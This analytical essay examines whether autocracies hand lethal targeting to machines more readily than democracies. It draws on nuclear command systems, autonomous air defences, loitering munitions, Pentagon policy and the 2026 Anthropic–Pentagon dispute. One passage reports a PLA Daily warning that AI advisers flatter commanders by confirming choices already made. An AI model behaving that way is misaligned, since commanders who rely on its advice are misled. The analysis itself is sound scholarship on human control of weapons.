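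Suppose a ruler wants 600 drones over his capital day and night. If each operator flies one drone in an eight-hour shift, he needs 1,800 operators. If software flies the drones and alerts an operator only when it finds something suspicious, one operator might manage 20 drones, and 90 operators would be enough. Most rulers could find 90 reliable people among their relatives and old comrades. Letting the software approve the shots as well would replace only those 90, and the ruler would lose much of his control over who gets shot. He would still need mechanics and armourers, who can also sabotage a drone.

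Distrust gives a ruler a reason to remove people from the decision to kill only in narrower circumstances. Even hand-picked operators might refuse to fire on their own neighbours, or mutineers might cut the radio links. He could instead address the first problem by using operators from a distant province, as rulers have long done with soldiers.

### Perimeter and Eisenhower's generals

Nuclear weapons provide the longest record of an autocracy and a democracy dealing with the same problem: how to retaliate if an attack kills the leaders or cuts them off. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, while the United States authorized senior officers in advance to retaliate.

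The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the Soviet system, and gave Western readers the first details of it. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair 1993) describes a test on 13 November 1984. The General Staff sent a coded message to a radio station near Moscow, which ordered a rocket to launch. In flight, the rocket transmitted an order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which fired. In a war, the message would unlock the station, and its equipment would monitor for nuclear explosions nearby and a break in contact with the General Staff. If it detected both, it would form a launch order by itself, and missile crews in the field would play no part. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out some mechanical procedures and that the rest was "totally automated".

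Others have disputed how automatic Perimeter was. Smith (2009), in *The Dead Hand*, reported on interviews with former Soviet officials. Some doubted that the system was ever fully deployed, but the interviews also raised the possibility that it had been fully automatic. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarizing an article in *Wired*, wrote that one man in a bunker would make the final decision.

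Pavel Podvig, who runs a research project on Russia's nuclear forces, gives the best recent account in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). The country's leaders first had to issue a preliminary command. A reserve command post could then order a launch only if it confirmed nuclear explosions and the loss of both the leadership and the General Staff's central post. Podvig says nobody knows how much autonomy the people in the reserve post had. Soviet documents show that in the 1980s officials discussed an automatic mode, which they would switch on in a crisis after warning the enemy. The idea did not win enough support, and Podvig concludes that the system never operated that way. Blair's informants may have been describing what the equipment could do rather than what the leadership allowed.

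In the late 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower approved instructions that let a few top commanders, including the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe, use nuclear weapons if an attack came and they could not reach him. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) explains that the instructions did not clearly distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on major forces overseas. If Soviet tanks had overrun the American army in West Germany, a general could have been the first to use nuclear weapons. Eisenhower tightened the wording several times. He thought giving such authority to a local commander would be "getting pretty far out", and he wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions. The commanders' authority lasted only until someone could reach the president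 or his successor. Blair believed arrangements of this kind continued until at least the mid-1980s.

The American and Soviet conditions were much alike. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, a partly declassified instruction to Strategic Air Command, applies when a nuclear attack "has in fact occurred" and communication with the Joint Chiefs is impossible. But the Americans relied on generals to judge whether the conditions were met, while the Soviets built equipment to detect them and to bypass missile crews. This historical case fits Horowitz's argument best.

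This is still only one pair of states, and distrust of soldiers isn't the only possible explanation. Podvig points out that the Soviet Union, unlike the United States, had no early-warning radars far from its borders, so its leaders had less time to decide. In a *Wired* article excerpted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, two Russian informants, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, said that Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders, who would have less reason to launch in a panic if they were sure that Moscow could strike back after an attack. Podvig also thinks the General Secretary almost certainly could not order a launch alone, whereas an American president could. The Soviet system seems to have distrusted its leaders as well as its soldiers.

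North Korea's nuclear law of September 2022 goes further on paper than anything the Soviets adopted. It requires a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command of the country's nuclear forces. North Korea is the clearest surviving case of one-family rule, so the law fits the idea that personal dictators delegate more. But "automatically" may mean only that officers already have their orders, and a small nuclear state has reason to fear losing its leader whether or not he trusts his officers.

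### China: humans plan, machines execute

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Communist Party rather than the state. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, dates a turn in PLA doctrine to the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a National Defense University textbook that treats "intelligentized warfare" as the main form of future war. In such warfare, AI and human-machine teams give one side the advantage. NIDS (2022), the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, summarizes the concept as one in which uncrewed systems will do most of the fighting while humans withdraw to the rear to decide strategy and command campaigns. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, told 80,000 Hours that some Chinese scholars foresee a "battlefield singularity", when war becomes too fast for humans to control.

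The Chinese army's newspaper, PLA Daily, nevertheless insists on human command. On New Year's Eve 2024 it published an article saying that AI should enhance human agency, not replace it, according to The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025). DT Next, an Indian newspaper, quotes the article as recommending a model in which "humans plan and AI executes", with people making the final decisions.

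An analysis in War on the Rocks counted the paper's articles asserting the human commander's final authority over AI. They rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while its articles on AI in general rose from 967 to 2,513, so their share of AI coverage grew from about 5% to 6%. These counts cover only what a party newspaper prints and give no information about how Chinese drones are configured.

The slogan does not exclude autonomous weapons either. If a commander plans an attack on a tank battalion and AI executes it, the software could choose each tank. In the NIDS account, the human commands a campaign, which he can do without approving individual shots. This reading is an inference from doctrine. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so nobody has been able to observe how the PLA delegates lethal decisions in one.

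Party control may itself explain some of the insistence on human commanders. The party governs its army through officers whom it can promote, indoctrinate and arrest, and it can't control an algorithm in these ways. Coup-proofed armies also already have many officers who tell commanders what they want to hear, and AI advisers might do the same. The South China Morning Post reported a warning in PLA Daily that AI tends to flatter its users and could confirm choices a commander had already made by ignoring the alternatives.

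In January 2026 China removed Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces, and Liu Zhenli, the head of its joint staff department. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) reports that the official charges included corruption and endangering the party's absolute control of the army, and that outside analysts offer competing explanations. If distrust of officers leads to automation, the effect might be visible after such a purge, and in April PLA Daily did call for faster integration of AI. But *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* reports that the newspaper's reason was the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, where AI had helped at every stage from intelligence to the assessment of strikes. On that evidence, Chinese writers want AI at least partly because two democracies have used it successfully.

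The army still talks about trusting its officers despite the purges. Jamestown Foundation's *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal* describes how it has tightened political control since 2025 but still considers it critical that front-line commanders can plan for themselves.

Chinese leaders may doubt their officers' competence more than their loyalty. The Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) finds that PLA writings often treat AI as a shortcut that can make up for a lack of combat experience. An inexperienced army in a democracy could reason the same way.

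It is harder to establish what China has fielded than what its officers write. The military has said that it uses AI on several weapon platforms, including uncrewed ones, but the AI could be doing anything from navigating to choosing targets. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, it showed uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and submarines. The Takshashila Institution sees a gap between successful demonstrations and what is expected of deployed systems. China does have older weapons that pick their own targets, including Harpy drones bought from Israel in the 1990s and automatic guns on its warships. Democracies also have drones and guns of these kinds.

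### Russia: a mutiny and a jammed front

Russia's use of autonomous targeting is better documented, though largely by Ukraine. Examples include the V2U drone, the strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, and the Lancet, a loitering munition that, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), uses a computing module from the American company Nvidia to track targets by itself. Scientific American's *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger* reports that the arms maker Kalashnikov announced in July 2017 that it was developing a machine gun with a neural network to decide whether to shoot. Russia's stated policy is that humans should keep control of such weapons but that each state may decide how, which would rule out very little.

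Distrust isn't needed to explain any of this, since jamming has pushed Ukraine in the same direction. Russia has also kept sending large numbers of men to attack on foot, which one would not expect from a government eager to do without soldiers.

Vladimir Putin has had good reason to fear armed men. In June 2023, Yevgeny Prigozhin's Wagner mercenaries seized a military headquarters in Rostov and drove most of the way to Moscow, and few soldiers on the ground tried to stop them. Within days, the head of the National Guard, which answers directly to Putin, said it would receive tanks and other heavy weapons. Putin thus responded to the most serious mutiny of his rule with ordinary coup-proofing, strengthening a rival service under a loyal commander and giving more weapons to human troops.

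Russia's uncrewed nuclear weapons fit Horowitz's argument somewhat better. In 2018 Putin spoke about a nuclear-armed underwater drone, later named Poseidon, and Russian sources have speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers. By contrast, Robin Rand, the American general in charge of the nuclear bomber force in 2016, said he liked "the man in the loop" on the new B-21. But Horowitz also suggests that Russia's weakness in conventional forces could explain its interest in these weapons. A drone also does not necessarily decide for itself when to launch a nuclear attack.

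### Should party states, personal rulers and juntas differ?

Talmadge predicts that personal dictators and juntas will fear coups most. A personal dictator deliberately keeps institutions too weak to outlast him, so a rival only has to arrest or kill one man. A junta has shown by its own example how to take power. Single-party states with strong institutions should be about as safe from coups as stable democracies. If fear of soldiers drives regimes to delegate killing to machines, Kim Jong Un should be more willing to do it than the Chinese Communist Party.

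Horowitz's reasoning points the other way. He observes in a footnote that Leninist regimes such as China tend not to set rival forces against each other, which would make them even more prone to centralizing force through AI. Both he and Talmadge can be right. Personal rulers have a stronger motive to replace soldiers, as Talmadge's theory implies, but they also face the obstacle Horowitz identifies, because they depend more on rival services that a single robotic force would upset. A party state has less to fear from its officers but would find the change easier. The theory therefore does not settle which kind of autocracy would replace its soldiers first.

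The categories also overlap in practice. Xi Jinping heads a party state, but he has purged its highest officers much as a personal ruler might. Coups happen in weak democracies too. Talmadge counts three in Turkey between 1960 and 1980 and two in Thailand since 2006. If fear of coups leads states to delegate to machines, a state's recent coups should predict delegation better than its Polity score does.

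After Myanmar's coup of February 2021, thousands of soldiers and police deserted or defected, and the junta was soon losing ground to rebels. In 2024 it began to enforce conscription, which brought more unwilling men into the army. It also bought large numbers of drones, but nobody has publicly shown that it let them choose targets. This is weak evidence about what the junta wanted, because its engineers may have been unable to build drones that could do so.

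No study has compared how much party states, personal dictatorships and juntas delegate to machines. The 2022 study of who acquired armed drones does not answer the question, because most of those drones were remote-controlled. A better test would be which units get autonomous weapons first. An army facing jamming would give them to its front-line brigades, as Russia and Ukraine seem to be doing. A ruler who wanted protection from his own soldiers would give them to his palace guards.

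## Which states first fielded weapons that choose their own targets?

In 1943 Germany and the United States both began using torpedoes that steered themselves towards propeller noise. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, points out that if homing munitions count as selecting their targets, autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War. By that standard a dictatorship and a democracy got them in the same year. Most analysts use a stricter definition, because the crew that released such a torpedo had usually already found the convoy or submarine it wanted to hit.

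*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, is the fullest inventory of weapons that play a larger part in choosing their targets. It lists 154 military systems whose software helps to find, track or attack targets. Of these, 24 were unarmed or possibly unarmed, 50 left the decision to fire to a person, and 49 could attack without a person's direct involvement. SIPRI could not tell whether the other 31, mostly air defences, could do so. *Where to draw the line* (2017), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, partly overlaps with this inventory, and the *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (2021) has more recent information on air defences.

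The table lists the best-known systems and some Soviet, Russian and Chinese counterparts. It gives each state's Polity score for the year, on a scale from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic).

| System | State and year | Polity score | What it looks for | Use | Human's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drozd, on tanks | Soviet Union, 1978 | −7 | Incoming anti-tank missiles | Defensive | Crew switch it on; no time for a veto |
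| AK-630 naval gun | Soviet Union, late 1970s | −7 | Missiles, aircraft | Defensive | Crew can veto |
| Phalanx naval gun | United States, 1980 | 10 | Missiles, aircraft, fast boats | Defensive | Crew can veto in automatic mode |
| Aegis, on warships | United States, 1983 | 10 | Missiles, aircraft | Defensive in automatic mode | Crew can veto in automatic mode |
| Patriot | United States, 1984 | 10 | Missiles, aircraft | Defensive | Crew approve or can veto, depending on the mode |
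| Harpy | Israel, about 1990 | 9 | Radars | Offensive | Crew set the area and type of radar; none after launch |
| Harpy, imported | China, 1990s | −7 | Radars | Offensive | As in Israel |
| Type 730 naval gun | China, about 2004 | −7 | Missiles, aircraft | Defensive | Crew can reportedly veto |
| Brimstone missile | Britain, 2005 | 10 | Armoured vehicles | Offensive | Crew set the area; from 2008 they could also guide it by laser |
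| SGR-A1 sentry gun | South Korea, 2006 | 8 | People | Defensive | Operator decides whether to fire |
| S-400 | Russia, 2007 | 4 | Missiles, aircraft | Defensive | Crew approve or can veto, depending on the mode |
| Super aEgis II sentry gun | South Korea, 2010 | 8 | People | Defensive | Can fire alone, but owners reportedly require an operator |
| Kargu-2 drone | Turkey, 2020 | −4 | Vehicles, people | Offensive | Disputed |

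The years are approximate dates of entry into service, except those for the sentry guns, which mark the end of development. By some accounts, the Drozd did not reach Soviet units until 1983. Polity's main series ends in 2018, so Turkey's score is from that year.

### How a naval gun decides

The Phalanx gun is a ship's last protection against missiles that have got past its other defences. Horowitz explains that an operator normally picks out the incoming missile or aircraft and fires. If too many arrive at once, the operator can switch to an automatic mode, in which the computer picks the targets and fires. The operator can stop it with an override switch. More than two dozen militaries have guns of this kind.

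According to SIPRI, when the gun is in automatic mode and its radar finds an object, the computer checks whether the object is getting closer, whether it will hit the ship if it stays on its present path, and whether its speed falls within limits the crew can adjust. If the object passes all three checks, the gun fires. If several objects pass, it fires first at the one that poses the most immediate threat.

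Suppose two objects are each five kilometres from a ship 200 metres long and flying at 250 metres a second. One is heading one degree to the side of the ship's centre and will pass within about 90 metres of it, so it may well hit the ship. The other is ten degrees off and will pass almost 900 metres away. The gun would fire at the first and ignore the second, without checking what either object is. Few harmless things fly straight at a warship at that speed, and the first object would arrive in 20 seconds. Many larger air defence systems send out a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but guns like the Phalanx seldom do. Their safety depends on where and when the crew turns on the automatic mode.

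Systems that protect tanks have even less time to react. SIPRI cites an estimate that a system with a 0.3-second reaction time could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was fired from at least 400 metres away. All 17 models that SIPRI found therefore handle everything from detection to firing by themselves. The crew can switch the system off, but nobody can veto an individual shot.

### How the Harpy decides

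In 1982 Israel destroyed Syrian air defences in Lebanon using decoy drones and missiles that homed in on radar signals. The Israeli Harpy built on that experience. Its crew programs a route and an area in which it may attack. Once there, it switches on a sensor that detects radar signals and dives at a radar of the right type. SIPRI describes a newer version, the Harpy NG, that can turn to secondary targets if it doesn't find its preferred ones. It can stay in the air for nine hours. Most weapons of this kind destroy themselves if they find no target.

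The Harpy is useful because it can wait so long. A radar crew that sees a missile coming can switch off its radar for a few minutes and hope that the missile misses. With a Harpy overhead, the crew has to either risk being hit or keep the radar off for hours, which leaves its own missiles without radar.

A Harpy's crew chooses a type of target but may know nothing about the particular radar that the weapon attacks. If the enemy drives another radar into the area an hour after launch, the Harpy may hit that one. Horowitz notes that it would destroy a radar on top of a school as readily as one on a military base. He still thinks it is no less predictable than existing weapons, because its targeting rule is simple.

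Israel's later Harop can attack radars by itself or send video to an operator, who can call off the dive until a few seconds before impact. SIPRI concluded that armies seemed to keep the fully autonomous mode for radars and preferred an operator for targets such as armoured vehicles. Azerbaijan, an autocracy that Polity scored −7, reportedly kept an operator in control when it used the Harop against Armenian forces in April 2016. The drone's six targets included a bus full of volunteers.

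### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003 and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The crew that fired at the Tornado had about a minute to decide. By some accounts, the battery that hit the F/A-18 was in automatic mode when an officer ordered its launchers made ready, and it fired without a further order.

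The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq launched nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriots were defending. If the software had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms along with nine real ones. Crews who had trained mostly against missiles were unlikely to expect so many of the alarms to be false.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working with Patriot and other US Army air defences. He argues that people are bad at watching an automated system and stepping in when it errs, and that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The shootdowns are therefore evidence against treating a veto as a reliable safeguard.

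The Patriot's killing of coalition airmen also tests the idea that democracies punish mistakes by machines. Democratic publics should mind the deaths of their own side's airmen most, and newspapers covered the cases. In 2005 a Pentagon advisory board recommended giving operators more control over the Patriot. But Horowitz notes that nobody was held personally accountable, and the weapon spread. According to CSIS's *Patriot*, 18 countries now operate it.

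Human control had failed in a different way in July 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian signal, but the crew, under stress, believed a fighter was descending to attack them. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence operators, examines this case, the Patriot shootdowns, and the later shootdowns of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in 2020. Russian-made missiles hit both of the later planes, and Iran's Revolutionary Guard fired on the one near Tehran. Crews have made fatal errors with these systems under different kinds of government.

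### What the UN panel found in Libya

In 2021 newspapers around the world reported that a drone might have hunted down people by itself for the first time. The story came from one paragraph in a report of more than 500 pages by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021). In 2020 Turkey was helping the government in Tripoli fight the forces of the warlord Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys "were subsequently hunted down and remotely engaged" by drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small four-rotor Turkish loitering munition. It said these systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

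The panel established that Turkey had sent the Kargu-2 to Libya in breach of the embargo, but not that one had chosen its own target. The panel's account of the attacks joins drones and autonomous weapons with "or", so the sentence would be true if remotely piloted drones had made every attack. The phrase "remotely engaged" also fits an operator better than a machine acting alone. The panel described how the weapons were programmed, but it gave no date, place or victim for an autonomous attack, and cited no evidence for one in that paragraph. It identified the Kargu-2's transfer on 27 May 2020, two months after the offensive began.

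It is equally unclear whether anyone died. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis from West Point, calls the episode a "possible use". Zachary Kallenborn, quoted by KPBS (2021), wrote that if anyone was killed in an autonomous attack, it would probably be the first known case. In Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021), anonymous Turkish military sources said their side had used Kargu-2s several times in Libya. They said the drones flew to the target area by themselves and operators on the ground then decided whether to strike. The sources had an interest in denying the story, but nobody has published evidence that contradicts them.

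The panel's list of embargo violations also includes a Harpy. The entry gives the date 6 April 2020 and does not identify the sender. Nobody disputes that a Harpy chooses its own targets, yet it attracted far less attention than the Kargu-2, presumably because it attacks radars.

### Reading the table for and against

Democracies were early, but the Soviet Union had automatic guns on its ships and tanks at about the same time as the United States, or slightly before. Both countries had good engineers, and each feared the other's missiles. By 2017, SIPRI counted 89 countries with automatic air defences. The United States had produced 11 types and Russia eight, more than any other country. Regime type seems to have made little difference to the adoption of automatic defences against missiles.

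The evidence for democratic restraint comes from offensive weapons. In the 1990s Germany, Britain and the United States began developing loitering munitions that could choose their own targets, but all three later cancelled them. SIPRI lists technical problems and cost among the reasons, but it also considers the controversy over autonomous targeting a key one. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon that it could not control at all times. British pilots in Afghanistan could not use the original Brimstone because their rules of engagement required a human to control it. Britain therefore added laser guidance. The United States pioneered systems to protect tanks but hesitated to field them, partly because the explosions could kill nearby civilians or friendly infantry. It had not fielded one as of 2017, but later bought Israel's Trophy.

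These three democracies had the engineers but held back, as the claim about democratic restraint predicts. Israel, another democracy, went ahead. SIPRI found four operational loitering munitions that could work entirely by themselves, and Israel made all of them. It also sold the Harpy abroad, including to China. Israel had hostile air defences close to its borders, while Britain and Germany in the 1990s had no comparable enemy nearby, so threat may explain the difference among the democracies better than their politics. It is also unclear whether an autocracy in Britain's position would have kept the programme, because China, the Harpy's best-known autocratic buyer, was also worried about enemy radars.

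### Does regime type show when the targets are people?

Most of the systems in the table look for objects. Some of these objects, such as radars and tanks, have crews, but the software's task is easier when it doesn't need to tell one person from another. Democratic scruples, if they matter at all, should matter most for weapons that look for people.

By 2017 SIPRI had found only three such sentry guns, all built by democracies: Israel's Sentry Tech, which guarded the border with Gaza, and South Korea's SGR-A1 and Super aEgis II. They detect body heat and movement but cannot tell soldiers from civilians, although the SGR-A1 could reportedly recognise raised arms as surrender. The SGR-A1 and Sentry Tech reportedly alert an operator, who speaks to the intruder through the gun's audio equipment and decides whether to shoot.

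The maker of the Super aEgis II, DODAAM, designed it to detect, warn and shoot a person by itself. Prospective buyers reportedly worried that it would make mistakes, so DODAAM added a mode in which an operator must enter a password and then give the order to fire, and another in which the operator can only veto. The company says all its customers use the first of these modes. Those customers reportedly include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which Polity scores −10 and −8.

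This is a small but useful test because speed hardly matters. The gun can detect a person three kilometres away in daylight, and someone walking from there would take over half an hour to reach it. The owners could therefore choose whichever mode they preferred, and two monarchies chose the same one as the democracies. However, the evidence is the manufacturer's word, and the Gulf states use the guns to protect air bases and infrastructure, where a mistaken shooting could easily kill their own staff. These rulers might choose differently for a border or a crowd.

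Up to 2021, states did not differ by regime type in whether they let weapons choose human targets. Nobody has shown that any government routinely let a machine select and shoot people without human approval, unless one counts landmines, which states of every kind have laid. Turkey, a mixed regime by its Polity score, might be an exception if the reports from Libya are right. Since 2022, both Russia and Ukraine have faced claims of such attacks, so their war has not produced a clear divide either.

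### Why statistics cannot settle it yet

Too few states have fielded these weapons for a regression to estimate the effect of regime type reliably. Suppose that five of 160 states have fielded a certain kind of autonomous weapon, and that 95 of the 160 are democracies. If regime type made no difference, all five would be democracies about 7 per cent of the time. Even if all five were democracies, then, that would be weak evidence that regime type matters, and the pattern would no longer hold if one of them were reclassified. Five cases are also too few to separate the effect of regime type from the effects of wealth, technology and threat all at once.

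The inventories also exaggerate the role of democracies. SIPRI concentrated on twelve of the largest arms producers, and all but Russia and China were democracies by Polity's standard in 2017. The number of democracies in its dataset mostly reflects that choice. SIPRI's sources, such as company websites, newspapers and YouTube videos, cover open societies more fully than closed ones.

Alliances make it hard to count independent decisions. Eighteen countries have Patriots, but buyers such as Kuwait and Saudi Arabia got a design whose automatic modes American engineers had written, so it would be a mistake to count 18 separate choices to automate. In Libya, a Turkish drone was used to fight for a Libyan government, and it is unclear whose regime type should count.

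The hardest problem is that autonomy is often a software setting. A Super aEgis II looks the same whether its owner requires a password or lets it fire on its own, and a Harop looks the same with or without an operator. Bächle and Bareis (2025) observe in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* that it often remains vague how autonomous such systems are, if at all. Of the 130 armed systems with targeting software in SIPRI's inventory, 31 are unclear cases. States that own a system with an automatic mode also may not use that mode. Paul Scharre told 80,000 Hours that countries have not widely used the automated modes of their air defences in conflicts.

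A dataset that could answer the question would record the settings that each state authorised each year. For every weapon, it would show which modes existed, who could switch them on and against what targets, and how large an area the weapon could search and for how long. It would also need the share of attacks made without a human's approval, and measures of jamming and of the time available to react. It would have to include states that, like Britain, had the technology and turned it down. Much of this information is secret, but accident inquiries reveal some of it, and so can the software in drones that an enemy recovers.

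Comparing different owners of the same weapon would be more practical than comparing all states. Democracies and autocracies both operate the Patriot, so the hardware could not explain a difference in their standard settings. Researchers could also follow one army through a change of regime. Turkey's Polity score fell from 9 in 2013 to −4 in 2016, while its armed forces kept many of the same weapons. If regime type matters, Turkey should then have loosened its rules for using those weapons' automatic modes, provided that its wars and enemies had not changed. But Turkey began fighting in Syria in 2016, so researchers would need to separate the effect of the war from that of the regime.

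## Have law, politics and companies kept humans deciding in the United States and Israel?

Armies keep most of what they let their software do secret, but lawsuits, leaks and hearings have exposed a good deal of it in the United States and Israel, the two democracies that have used the most AI in war. If accountability keeps humans in charge of killing, then government rules, legislatures, courts, the press or software suppliers should have delayed, or at least shaped, the transfer of decisions to machines in both countries.

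### The Pentagon's own rule

American policy rests on Directive 3000.09, an order from the Pentagon's leaders to their own department. Congress did not pass it, and later leaders can rewrite it. The current version took effect on 25 January 2023.

The directive allows the department to build autonomous weapons if they pass a senior review or qualify for an exemption, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. In the review, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries must approve the weapon before development starts and again before it reaches the troops. They check, among other things, that realistic tests have shown the weapon to work and that its operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Defensive guns and missiles that protect a base or a crewed ship from sudden attack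 are exempt if an operator supervises them and they do not target people.

The rule also has gaps. It does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has flown armed drones for years (Human Rights Watch 2023). The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need, which is when the pressure to delegate is greatest, and Human Rights Watch urged the Pentagon to limit its use of these waivers. The 2023 revision lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits.

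"Human judgment" is still a meaningful standard. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, note that a weapon that cannot finish an attack as its operator intended must break it off or ask for further instructions. They also quote American diplomats, who told other governments that an operator who reflexively approves whatever the system recommends is exercising "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". A well-designed automatic weapon can therefore meet the standard even when a weapon with a person in the loop does not.

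The directive has clearly shaped American weapons by requiring tests and signatures, but it is harder to tell whether it has held any back. Just Security found no reports that the United States had fielded an offensive weapon that works entirely by itself, although the Pentagon has never explicitly denied fielding one. The confusion that CSIS described may have helped keep such weapons from being fielded, since officials who wrongly believe that a rule bans something will tend not to propose it. But American forces have also had less need of them, because they have not had to fight through jamming as heavy as that in Ukraine.

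In 2026 the US government began pushing in the opposite direction from its own rule. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy with a passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In June the president told the armed forces to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. The White House's 90-day deadline for updating the directive fell in early September, but the latest published version still appears to be that of 2023. In October Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. By December officials were setting near-term deadlines for it, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

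### What Anthropic refused

The most public attempt to keep a human in the decision came from a supplier, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. It had sold to American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. They prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts of the quarrel that followed.

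In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Hegseth's January strategy then required an "any lawful use" clause in all the department's AI contracts. A lawful use could include an autonomous weapon that had passed the Pentagon's own review.

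Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected mainly on grounds of reliability, telling the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare dependably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Ukrainian forces give a similar reason for keeping pilots, and it would no longer hold if the software improved enough. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

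Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called the concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either declare the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing essential industries, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, under powers that Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems.

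The Pentagon had a serious argument. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, testified that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. No commander would want to wait for a company's permission during an attack. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer 2026) that a vendor that keeps control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. Hegseth also argued on democratic grounds that decisions about the armed forces belong to the commander-in-chief and the American people rather than to "unelected tech executives".

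The argument about operations is weaker because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms. It could not see how the military used Claude, or alter a model or switch it off once the military had it. If an officer had broken the contract in an emergency, Claude would have kept working and the company could, at most, have made a legal complaint afterwards. Hegseth's point about democracy is stronger, because the theory that democracies will delegate less relies on voters, courts and legislatures, not company managers. However, a democracy does let a company refuse its own defence ministry, explain why in the newspapers, and sue.

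### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin ruled almost entirely for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing. She wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". The justification on file was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. Lin also noted that on 4 March, after the designation had been signed, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract to say "I think we are very close here".

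The appeals court in Washington, D.C., sided with the Pentagon. In April it declined to suspend the other designation while the case went on, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military technology during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably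 agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

By December 2026 one court had declared a designation illegal, another had upheld a parallel one, and neither case was necessarily over. In practice, the Pentagon had won. A week after Lin's ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic* reported that the ruling left the department free to change suppliers, and that the department planned to finish removing Claude by 30 September.

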